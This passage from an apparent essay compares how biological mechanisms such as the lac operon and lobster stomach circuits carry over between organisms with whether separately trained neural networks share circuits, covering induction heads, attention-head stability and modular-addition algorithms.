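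Researchers can also connect fields that have studied the same mechanism separately. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that one field often identifies the parts of a mechanism and another the operations, and that matching them is evidence for both. Their example is the Golgi apparatus, which microscopists had seen in stained cells since the nineteenth century. In 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade argued that it was an artefact, partly because they could produce similar shapes from materials much like those used to stain cells. Palade later found that newly made proteins move from the ribosomes to the Golgi area, where the cell concentrates them in vesicles. Another stained cell could not have shown that the structure was real, because he and Claude suspected the stain of producing it, but the evidence from protein movement did not depend on the stain.

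One experiment can do more than one of these things. When Rothman's group put a yeast protein into a mammalian extract, they exchanged a part and also connected yeast genetics to the biochemistry of mammalian cells.

### Preparations, parts and phenomena

All four schemas began in a convenient preparation, but none became general through work on that preparation alone. Each preparation suits only certain experiments. Katz had to turn from the frog to the squid to study calcium entry, and biologists assembled the account of protein synthesis from work on rats, bacteria and viruses. Researchers who switch preparations have to assume that the mechanism stays the same, but the switch can also reveal that it doesn't.

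Researchers agreed less about the basic parts than it seems in hindsight. Biochemists agreed on what citrate and amino acids were. Physiologists agreed on sodium and potassium but not on channels. This partial agreement was enough for physiologists to measure the same currents in new cells and compare results.

Biologists could also recognise each phenomenon without knowing its mechanism, by measuring oxygen uptake, a swing in voltage, a response in the next cell or the amount of new protein. This let them find exceptions. Physiologists defined a synapse by the passage of a signal between cells, so Furshpan and Potter's recordings from the crayfish junction, where current flows directly between cells, could show that the chemical schema had limits. If physiologists had defined a synapse as a place where a nerve releases a transmitter, the crayfish junction would not have counted as one, and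 the schema would have held at every synapse by definition.

### Four successes

All four schemas spread widely, so we can't tell from them alone whether the conditions they shared helped them spread. Schemas that failed to spread may have had the same advantages. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of successful schemas began in a convenient preparation, and so did 80% of unsuccessful ones. Knowing that a new schema began in one would then raise its odds of success by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.9/0.8). We can't estimate the second percentage from a list of successes. Four successes can show that a condition is unnecessary, if one of them lacked it, but they can't show that the condition makes success more likely.

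The lac operon is a useful comparison because it had many of the same advantages and only part of it spread. François Jacob and Jacques Monod published their theory in 1961, using this set of *E. coli* genes for digesting lactose as a main example. The bacteria grow fast, and Monod's group could measure how much of the enzyme they made without knowing how the genes were controlled. The theory also joined two lines of research. Jacob recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Genetics of the bacterial cell* (1965), that Monod studied this enzyme at one end of a corridor at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, while André Lwoff's group, which Jacob had joined, worked at the other end on viruses that lie dormant in bacteria. To their surprise, the same kind of control seemed to explain both, with a repressor keeping the genes off until something disables it.

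The theory also passed a good test. If a repressor acts at a site beside the genes, called the operator, then a mutation that damages either the repressor's gene or the operator could leave the genes permanently on. Jacob and his colleagues distinguished the two kinds of mutation using bacteria that had two copies of the region. A working repressor gene on one copy makes up for a broken one on the other, because the repressor moves through the cell and reaches both operators. But it cannot make up for a broken operator, so the genes next to that operator stay on while those on the other copy remain under control. Virus researchers already had mutants of both kinds, which encouraged Jacob to look for them in the lactose system, where he found both. The mutations also changed the output of all three proteins in the lactose system to the same extent, as expected if a single switch controls them.

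### *E. coli* and the elephant

In 1954, before the operon theory, Monod remarked that "anything found to be true of *E. coli* must also be true of elephants". The Dutch microbiologist Albert Jan Kluyver had made a similar claim in 1926, that everything was the same from the elephant to the butyric acid bacterium. Monod's remark holds quite well for the genetic code, but whether it holds for the operon depends on how much of the theory one includes.

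Struhl (1999), in *Fundamentally Different Logic of Gene Regulation in Eukaryotes and Prokaryotes*, considers many basic principles of gene regulation universal. Animals and plants, like bacteria, have proteins that attach to particular stretches of DNA and raise or lower the activity of nearby genes, and signals can change what these proteins do. In mammals, for example, the hormone cortisol binds to a receptor protein, which then regulates genes in broadly the same way as a bacterial regulator that responds to a sugar.

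The arrangement of genes in operons carried over poorly from bacteria to eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have nuclei. Macmillan's *Control of Gene Expression in Bacteria* notes that most eukaryotes lack operons. One reason is that their ribosomes usually translate only the first protein-coding sequence on a messenger RNA, whereas bacterial ribosomes can start again further along. Nematode worms do have many operons, but they cut the shared RNA into separate messengers before translating it.

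Bacterial and eukaryotic genes also differ in their default state. In bacteria, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA can reach most genes unless something blocks it. Eukaryotic cells wrap their DNA around proteins, which keeps the enzyme away from the place where copying starts. Struhl concludes that essentially all eukaryotic genes therefore need activators. He describes the yeast gene *HO*, where an activator called Swi5 binds first and brings in proteins that loosen the packaging. Only then can another activator, SBF, bind and help start the copying, and by that time Swi5 has left. In the operon diagram, a regulator acts by being bound to the DNA, so a biologist who filled in that diagram for *HO* would probably miss Swi5.

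Even the proteins that regulate genes find their binding sites differently in bacteria and eukaryotes. Wunderlich and Mirny (2009), in *Different gene regulation strategies revealed by analysis of binding motifs*, analysed more than 950 of the DNA patterns that these proteins recognise. They found that a bacterial protein can pick out one site in the whole genome, whereas eukaryotic proteins also bind at many places where they do nothing, and need clusters of sites to act at the right one. Genome size helps explain this difference. A pattern of 12 fixed bases should occur by chance about once in 17 million positions (4¹²). *E. coli* has about 9 million positions, counting both strands of its DNA, so we would expect less than one accidental match. A human genome has about 6 billion, so we would expect about 370.

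The theory was too narrow even for *E. coli*. Ptashne (2007), in *Repressors*, describes Jacob and Monod's picture as one in which only repressors control genes, a view biologists have since overturned. The lactose genes also need an activator, CAP, for full activity, and Jacob and Monod didn't know it existed. One of the virus genes they studied was a misleading example, because the copying enzyme binds to its start so strongly that a repressor alone can control it, while most genes have weaker starts. Lewis (2011), in *A tale of two repressors*, nevertheless says that the 1961 model survives "essentially unchanged" in textbooks. Ptashne and Lewis can both be right, because the repressor does block the lactose genes as Jacob and Monod thought, but they were wrong to treat repression as the whole of gene control.

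The agreement between their two systems gave Jacob and Monod less protection against this kind of mistake than it had seemed to. Both systems were in *E. coli*, and the two researchers had noticed the resemblance because a repressor controlled each one. A gene controlled mainly by an activator would have been a better check. Ellis Englesberg found such control in the 1960s in the genes *E. coli* uses to digest arabinose, another sugar.

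The lac repressor also shows how an exchange of parts can mislead. In 2001 Carolyn Cronin, Wendy Gluba and Heidi Scrable gave mice a repressor gene, rewritten to suit mammalian cells, and put lac operators beside a pigment gene. They could then change the animals' colour by giving or withholding a chemical similar to lactose. The bacterial switch works in a mammal, although no mammal uses it to control its own genes. In 1961 this result might have been taken as proof of Monod's claim that what is true of E. coli is true of elephants. The exchange of transfer RNA was stronger evidence because the bacterial part worked with the rabbit's own messenger RNA and ribosomes, whereas the experimenters gave the mouse both the repressor and the site it binds to.

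Jacob and Monod's methods were not obviously worse than those used to work out the genetic code. The code probably holds more widely than their model of gene control because so much else depends on the code, which is the reason Crick gave for its stability. A change in the control of one gene may affect little else, and Ptashne argues that evolution can easily add an activator or a repressor to a gene that lacks one. If so, good preparations and linking experiments helped biologists discover each mechanism's range, but evolutionary conservation determined that range. One comparison is not enough to establish this.

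### One rhythm from many circuits

A further question about a fitted model is whether its numbers hold in another animal of the same species. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder studied a small circuit that drives muscles in a lobster's stomach. Its pacemaker cells fire first, then cells called LP, then cells called PY, and the sequence repeats every second or two. They simplified the circuit to three model cells joined by seven synapses and asked how precisely the synapse strengths and cell properties must be tuned to produce this rhythm.

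They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which can combine in 150 ways. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths each and the other three six each, which gives 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 sets of synapses. They simulated all 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits, and about 20% produced the three bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, they took 15 measurements of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, from recordings of 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 measurements fell within the range found in the lobsters.

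The successful circuits varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, every conductance that Prinz and colleagues compared differed at least threefold. Some circuits with the same synapses but different cells produced quite different rhythms.

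A modeller who adjusts such a circuit until it matches one lobster has therefore found one of many possible solutions, and the match is no reason to expect the same synaptic strengths in another lobster. Averaging the strengths from several lobsters may not help either. Suppose a rhythm requires two conductances whose product is 12. One animal has 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. The averages are 4 and 4, with a product of 16, so a model built from the averages would fail even though both animals produce the rhythm.

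The simulation shows what can happen in a simplified circuit, but real lobsters might use only a small part of the range. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, dispute the conclusion that evolution builds circuits with such varied parameters, and question whether a database of models can settle the matter. Prinz and colleagues note that a real circuit also has to work when chemicals from elsewhere in the nervous system alter its cells, which could exclude many of the successful models. Experiments support a good deal of variation, but they don't show that real lobsters vary as widely as those models do. Goaillard and colleagues (2009) cite experiments in which currents and synaptic strengths differed several-fold between neurons of the same type. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*,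 connected living neurons to a simulated one to test whether adjusting the connections can make up for differences between cells.

Hodgkin and Huxley were less exposed to this problem because they measured the sodium and potassium currents separately instead of adjusting everything at once to match an impulse. Noble had to rely more on that kind of adjustment, and a missing calcium current went unnoticed. But even separate measurements don't all carry over from one animal to another. A modeller who moves on to another lobster can start with the same wiring, the same firing order and a weak synapse from LP to PY, but has to measure the other six synapses again.

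## Do separately trained neural networks contain the same mechanisms?

The universality hypothesis is interpretability research's counterpart to Monod's remark about *E. coli* and the elephant. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that different networks form similar features and connect them into similar circuits, even when the networks do different tasks. Its examples came from networks that classify photographs. Detectors for curved edges appeared in four networks of different design, and a couple of simple features like these also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects.

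Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Two units can respond to the same pictures while detecting different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies. They wanted researchers to identify the same features in several layers of many networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects those features.

The universality hypothesis holds that separately trained neural networks learn similar features and circuits. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) explains why this matters with a comparison to cell biology. If every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins, biologists might study only the cells of a few important species instead of cells in general. Without universality, interpretability researchers would likewise have to limit themselves to a few important models. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) still treats the hypothesis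 as unproven, but notes that if it is true, it may let researchers apply findings from toy models to the largest ones.

### What could take the place of common descent?

Pigeons and peas inherited their shared reactions from a common ancestor. Two separately trained networks have no common ancestor because each starts from its own random weights, so any mechanism they share developed independently in each. The closest biological parallel is unrelated viruses whose shells follow the same geometric rule because there are few ways to build a shell.

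A mechanism could arise repeatedly for three reasons. Networks often share an architecture, which limits the mechanisms they can form. They train on similar data, much of it from the same websites. They also usually have the same training objective, which for a language model is to predict the next piece of text. If these are the reasons, the mechanism should become less common when developers change the architecture, data or objective. Biologists have to argue that a shared mechanism had separate origins in two lineages before treating it as a sign that there are few alternatives, while interpretability researchers usually know from the start that two networks were trained separately.

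Some networks are descended from others. In fine-tuning, developers copy the weights of a trained network and train the copy further on new material, so the copy begins with every mechanism of its parent. In 2024 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the circuit that the language model Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. The same circuit did this job in versions that other developers had fine-tuned for conversation or arithmetic. This is good evidence of inheritance, though for only one ability and one family of models.

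Fine-tuning runs that start from the same network can look unrelated if researchers compare only the changes in weights. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares 15 runs that fine-tuned one network to predict brain activity, each with a different seed. The weight changes from two runs had a cosine similarity of only 0.026, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, but the resulting changes in predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The weight changes differed because the fine-tuning method restricts each run to randomly chosen directions.

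In distillation, developers train a new network, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. This is a looser kind of descent, because the new network may produce similar outputs through different mechanisms.

### Induction heads

The best-known candidate for a general schema comes from language models. These predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Most are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. For each position, a head divides a total attention of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, and copies most from those that get the most.

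An induction head helps a model continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Suppose the text so far is:

lamp river seven lamp

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of "river" now carries a record that "lamp" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current word, the second "lamp", with these records. The record at "river" matches, so most of the attention goes there.
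3. The head copies "river" from that position and raises its score as the next word.

The words are arbitrary, so the network doesn't need to have seen "lamp river" in training. This schema has two main roles, the previous-token head and the induction head.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines 34 transformers over the course of training for induction heads. The researchers also ran more than 50,000 ablations, disabling a head and measuring the effect. Models with one layer did not form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In models with more layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. In the same period, these models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this as the average prediction error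 at the 500th token minus the error at the 50th, so a fall from 3.0 to 2.6 gives a score of −0.4.

They then altered the architecture so that each position could use information about the previous one without a previous-token head. One-layer models now showed the sudden improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. This is better evidence than the shared timing alone, because many things change early in training.

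Olsson and colleagues claimed that induction heads exist in transformers of many sizes and that these heads account for most in-context learning. The two claims need different evidence. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for both in small attention-only models, but only correlational evidence for the second in large models. Krebs made a similar distinction between whether yeast has the reactions of the citric acid cycle and whether it gets most of its energy from them.

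They also identified induction heads by behaviour, counting a head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy and made that token more likely. In small models, they could confirm the two-step mechanism by tracing the weights. This was much harder in large models, so there is stronger evidence that the behaviour is widespread than that the mechanism is.

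Later work has mostly challenged the second claim. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, in 12 language models. When a prompt contained a few solved examples of a task, the models' performance depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Induction heads were still found across the models, but they mattered less to this kind of learning than earlier work had claimed. Many of the function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

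The timing of induction heads is harder to check in newer models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) re-examines when these heads form in three families of open models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, at around a billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers, mostly weights). OLMoE's checkpoints, the snapshots developers save during training, are about 20 billion tokens apart. Specialised circuits in other models often begin to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens, so in OLMoE they could begin to form before the first useful checkpoint.

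### When do two networks have "the same" circuit?

Researchers usually report a circuit as a list of attention heads, such as head 1 in layer 4. A head's number doesn't show which head does the same thing in another network. Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is, and that with a new training seed, any of them could perform the same function. So researchers who claim that another network has the same circuit have to specify in what respect it is the same.

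*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five respects in which mechanisms in separately trained networks can be compared. Trott modelled them on how neuroscientists compare cells in different brains, and he cites the lobster simulations of Prinz and colleagues to illustrate that similar behaviour can come from different circuits. The table gives his assessment of induction heads and the results of his study of a simpler kind of head.

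| Correspondence | What the two mechanisms share | Induction heads | 1-back heads in Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | the job they do | present in models of various sizes | not tested |
| Developmental | when they appear in training | similar | strong |
| Positional | their layer, or their relative depth | similar relative depth | weak |
| Relational | their connections to other components | shared by definition | not tested |
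| Configurational | their region in the space of weights or activations | no study known to Trott | not tested |

Trott considers only the functional correspondence strictly necessary. The other correspondences can strengthen the case that two circuits are the same, or show how they differ.

His study covers 1-back heads, which direct attention from each token to the one just before it. The previous-token head in an induction circuit is an example. He used Pythia, a set of open models made for research on training, in sizes of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size has nine versions trained from different seeds, so he had 36 networks, and he examined each at 16 checkpoints. He gave them sentences from ten English stories and measured how much attention each head paid to the previous token:

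R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it. If a head's attention to the previous token is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the second, third and fourth tokens of a four-token sentence, R is 0.8.

For each network, Trott tracked the highest 1-back attention score of any head. It rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for networks of the same size and 0.95 for networks of different sizes. In larger models, 1-back attention began slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

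These correlations make the agreement look more exact than it is. Any two curves that stay low, rise once and then stay high will correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later. Only a few of the checkpoints come after step 1,000, so the timing of the later part of the rise is known only roughly. The models of all four sizes were also trained on the same data with the same batch size, which may explain much of their shared timing.

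The layer in which the heads formed varied more. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest 1-back heads appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Across the four sizes, 1-back attention tended somewhat to peak in the middle layers, but there was little consistency beyond that.

Trott did not disable any heads in this study, so he could not say what they contribute to the models' predictions. Work on ambiguous words suggests that this gap matters, because heads that match in timing and attention can still differ in function. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looks at heads that attend from a word such as "lamb" to a word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". In Pythia models of 14 and 410 million parameters, candidate heads appeared at similar times. Trott's 2026 post *How a model got its weights* reports that disabling them made the models worse at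 telling the meanings apart, but did not remove the ability. Changing the sentences also revealed differences between the heads. Those in small models often seemed to do something simple, such as attending to the previous word, while those in larger models were less affected when the informative word moved.

### How much do individual parts match?

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested all the attention heads in transformers with 26 configurations of architecture and training. For models with 2, 4 or 8 layers, they trained 50 copies of each configuration from different seeds, and for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, they trained 5. They gave the copies the same prompts and matched each head in one copy with the head in the same layer of another copy that had the most similar attention pattern. A head's stability is the average similarity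 of its best matches across all the other copies. For example, a head whose best matches in three other copies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 has a stability of 0.7.

In an 8-layer model, the heads' average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in layer 5. The first and last layers matched well between networks and the middle layers matched worst, particularly in deeper models and with longer prompts. In the deeper layers, the less stable heads also mattered more to the network than other heads in the same layer. Training with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made the heads considerably more stable. Developers use weight decay for other reasons, but it partly determines how much two networks have in common.

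Heads can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so even unrelated heads have somewhat similar attention patterns. A stability of 0.70 therefore does not mean that 70% of the mechanism is shared. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the first and last layers resemble their neighbours, which makes a good match easy to find there. So the difference in stability between layers may partly reflect how varied the heads are within one network.

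Individual neurons match much less often. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens through language models trained from five different seeds and looked for neurons that were active on the same inputs. Only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart in the other networks, though these usually had a clear interpretation. The networks may share few features, or neurons may be the wrong parts to compare. Olah and colleagues had already found a vision network that spread its car feature over several neurons, most of which mainly detected dogs. Two networks could have the same feature but divide it among neurons differently.

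In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026), an independent researcher, makes the bolder claim that separately trained transformers compute the same function but write their residual streams in different coordinates, like two maps of a town, one with north at the top and the other with east. One rotation, calculated from a single batch of activations, was enough to carry features from one network to another without retraining. The experiments ranged from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70M.

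McCann could be right about the residual stream, and so could Bali and colleagues, who also found it relatively stable. But a rotation cannot explain the unstable heads. If two networks differed only by a rotation of their coordinates, every head in one would have a counterpart in the other with exactly the same attention pattern. The middle layers of the networks that Bali and colleagues trained differed by more than a rotation.

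Some networks also reach the same result in different ways. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes small transformers that learn to match opening and closing brackets. In the main runs, attention in layer 1 handled brackets far apart. A run with one additional seed reached comparable accuracy with attention in layer 0 instead. Researchers have seen similar variation in networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. These cases resemble the lobster circuits. A researcher who studied only one seed could not have known about the alternative.

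Distilling one model from another doesn't guarantee that similar heads will be at the same positions either. DistilGPT2 was trained to imitate GPT-2 small but has half as many layers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applies the same search for copying heads to both models and finds candidates at different positions. This is expected given the different numbers of layers, and the paper explicitly does not treat the result as evidence for a universal induction circuit. Finding out whether DistilGPT2 inherited the mechanism would require comparing how the heads in each model work together.

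### Size, training time and other architectures

Trott's 2026 post extends the comparison between seeds to a wider range of behaviour. He discusses Fehlauer and colleagues (2025), who compared the predictions of Pythia models trained from different seeds. After an initial stage in which the networks had learned almost nothing, their predictions quickly became similar, drifted apart, and then slowly became similar again, though less so in the smaller models. Trott saw much the same pattern in how Pythia models choose between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". He guesses that the early agreement comes from simple statistics, such as how often words occur, and the later agreement from a richer representation of language that only the larger models learn.

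If that is right, larger models should be more alike than smaller ones, and findings about them should carry over better. But most of this evidence concerns predictions, and networks that make the same predictions can work differently inside. Bali and colleagues found that deeper models had less stable heads in their middle layers. Both findings can be true, so it is risky to infer shared mechanisms from converging outputs.

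The main evidence on whole circuits is older. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits for several simple tasks throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The components appeared after similar numbers of tokens across model sizes. The head performing a particular function sometimes changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same, as one would expect if the schema is more stable than the parts that fill its roles. Trott also cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, who reported analogous circuits in models trained on different languages.

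Comparing different architectures is a harder test. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trains Pythia transformers, Mamba and RWKV on the same text, with six seeds each, and reports that their behaviour went through similar phases. Mamba and RWKV don't have a transformer's attention heads. Mamba therefore can't have the induction heads described in the schema above, and the similarity must have another source, such as the statistics of the text, so a researcher who finds the same learning phase in a new architecture still has to look for the mechanism.

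### Choosing a network's ancestry

Interpretability researchers can rerun a network's training and change one part of it, whereas biologists mostly can't rerun evolution. For example, a biologist who wonders whether mice have a mechanism because of their ancestry or their way of life can't restart mammalian evolution with a different ancestor.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses this advantage to study a temporary fault in Pythia models with 160 million parameters. In sentences that repeat one name and mention another once, the models favour the repeated name for part of training, although the other is correct. Of the nine training runs the paper examines, three changed the random seed, three changed only the order of the training data and three changed only the initial weights. At the worst point in each run, accuracy was between 14.7% and 36.3%, well below the 50% that guessing would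 give.

Replacing the second occurrence of the repeated name with a new name moved the models' preference towards the correct answer in all nine runs and reversed it in five. The fault therefore depends on the repetition and isn't specific to one random start. Because this experiment changed only the input, it doesn't by itself show that the same heads are responsible in every run.

All nine networks also had the same size and design and were trained on the same text. Researchers can vary these too, but each new training run costs money, and the largest models are prohibitively expensive to train. Trott notes that most developers release neither extra seeds nor checkpoints, and that the models they do release are not a representative sample of possible models. Trott also argues that researchers would still need a way to say how circuits in different networks resemble one another, and why,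 even if automated tools could soon find the circuits in any new network without generalising from old ones.

Relying on small models can also mean missing whole abilities. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave models stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes without another character knowing. The models had to predict where that character would look for it. The Pythia models performed at chance whatever their size. Two larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, improved late in training. They had trained on about ten times as many tokens as the Pythia models. The smallest OLMo 2 model did not benefit from the extra text, so both size and amount of training seem to matter.

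Before further training on instructions and preferences, even the two successful models did better than chance on false beliefs only when the text explicitly said what the character "thinks". Researchers can't use Pythia to look for the mechanism that produces this partial success, and OLMo 2 gives them only two models in which to compare it.

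## Do quantitative models of network mechanisms carry over to new networks?

Physiologists applied the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to new cells by keeping the form of the equations and measuring new constants. Interpretability researchers have a comparably precise formula for one small task, modular addition, and since 2023 they have tried to extend it to related tasks and other networks. For language models, they can predict roughly when one mechanism will form, but this prediction doesn't describe how the mechanism works.

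### A formula for clock arithmetic

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock. Modulo 5, for example, 2 + 4 = 1, because 6 is one more than 5. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. They trained the networks on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested them on the rest. The networks soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when their accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

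From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out that a trained network places the numbers on a circle, so that adding becomes turning:

1. The network converts the inputs a and b into the angles 2πka/p and 2πkb/p, and stores the sine and cosine of each. Here p is the modulus, and the frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle.
2. It multiplies these sines and cosines together and combines the products to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle.
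3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The correct answer always scores 1. With p = 5, k = 1, a = 2 and b = 4, the correct answer is c = 1, which scores cos(2π) = 1. Its neighbours on the circle, 0 and 2, score 0.31, while 3 and 4 score −0.81.

With a modulus of 113, a single frequency scores the right answer only slightly higher than the runner-up. The main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed therefore added the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer 8 away from the correct one scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, but at frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99.

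The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c. A sum of five cosines, with one fitted weight for each frequency, accounted for 95% of their variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with this sum, the error on the test pairs fell, so the remaining 5% had not been reducing the error. But they measured the 95% on the same scores they had used to fit the weights, so this was an easier test than Hodgkin and Huxley's prediction of an impulse's speed.

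Disabling parts of the network gave more independent evidence. The network did no better than chance without the five frequencies, and slightly better than before without all the others. The formula also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network would do with only its five frequencies, and this improved steadily before the jump in accuracy, which came as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to illustrate that this kind of analysis can explain how a network learns as well as how it works afterwards.

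### From clocks to card shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 ways of reordering five cards form another group. Mathematicians can represent each operation in a group by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the operations they represent.

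Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks do the same. On their account, a network turns a and b into matrices and multiplies them. Its score for each answer c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for doing the combined operation and then undoing c. If c is correct, undoing it cancels the combined operation, and the trace is as large as it can be. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice the score in the earlier formula.

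Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. But a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and networks with different seeds learned different ones. Among 50 networks trained on five-card shuffles, most learned two sets and some learned more. They took this as evidence for "weak" universality, in which networks share general principles, and against "strong" universality, in which networks share particular features and circuits. A researcher with a new network would know the form of the equation but still have to find out which terms it contains, as physiologists had to find out which currents a new cell has.

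Dashiell Stander and colleagues repeated the experiment with shuffles of five and six objects in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They found circuits based on cosets, certain equal-sized subsets of a group. For example, one coset contains the 24 five-card shuffles that put the first card in third place. A network can narrow 120 possible answers to one by determining which of several cosets contain the combined shuffle.

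The two accounts are hard to tell apart by how well they fit the scores. One of the sets of matrices that networks learned most often encodes where each card ends up, and cosets like this one record the same information, so a good fit to the matrices is partly a good fit to the cosets.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts left much of the networks' structure unexplained, and offers one that combines them. It also sets a stricter test by using the explanation to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. The proofs worked for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the others did not fit the new account either.

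Researchers may have no exact algorithm to look for when a task isn't a group operation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some modular operations lack one. It also finds that the measurements that track grokking in addition differ from those that track it in multiplication.

### Two algorithms for one task

Networks can also add in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm, which they called Pizza. (They called the original one Clock.) A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle, and uses the midpoint's direction to identify the answer. Its scores are:

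|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Modulo 5, the sums 3 + 3 and 2 + 4 both equal 1. With k = 1, Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. Pizza gives it 1 for 3 + 3 but only 0.31 for 2 + 4, because 2 and 4 are far apart on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. The correct answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles.

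Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a Pizza network, read off its frequency from how the network had arranged the inputs, and compared the Pizza and Clock formulas with the network's output scores. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula for about 75%. This is fairly close to what Hodgkin and Huxley did, since the frequency came from one part of the network and the formula predicted measurements from another. The test was easier, though, because Zhong and colleagues had devised the Pizza formula to explain this network.

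"The Clock and the Pizza" also found that the algorithm a network learns is partly predictable. It varied how much a transformer could use attention, from ordinary attention down to a fixed pattern that ignores the input. Networks with strong attention learned Clock, those with weak attention learned Pizza, and the switch between them was sharp. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher level of attention.

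These results cover only networks that arrange numbers in circles. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, 34% of those with one layer met the criterion for circles, but only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. The criterion was strict, so some of the other networks may have arranged the numbers in near-circles, but others used lines or more complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

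### Did the wider theory lose its detail?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

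The theorem needs a modulus that splits into factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13, so it doesn't apply to 113, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to an approximate coset, their term for a set of answers that are close together on the circle for that neuron's frequency. At frequency 14 and modulus 113, for example, answers that differ by 8 are neighbours. One frequency leaves several candidate answers, so the network combines a few frequencies to find the correct one.

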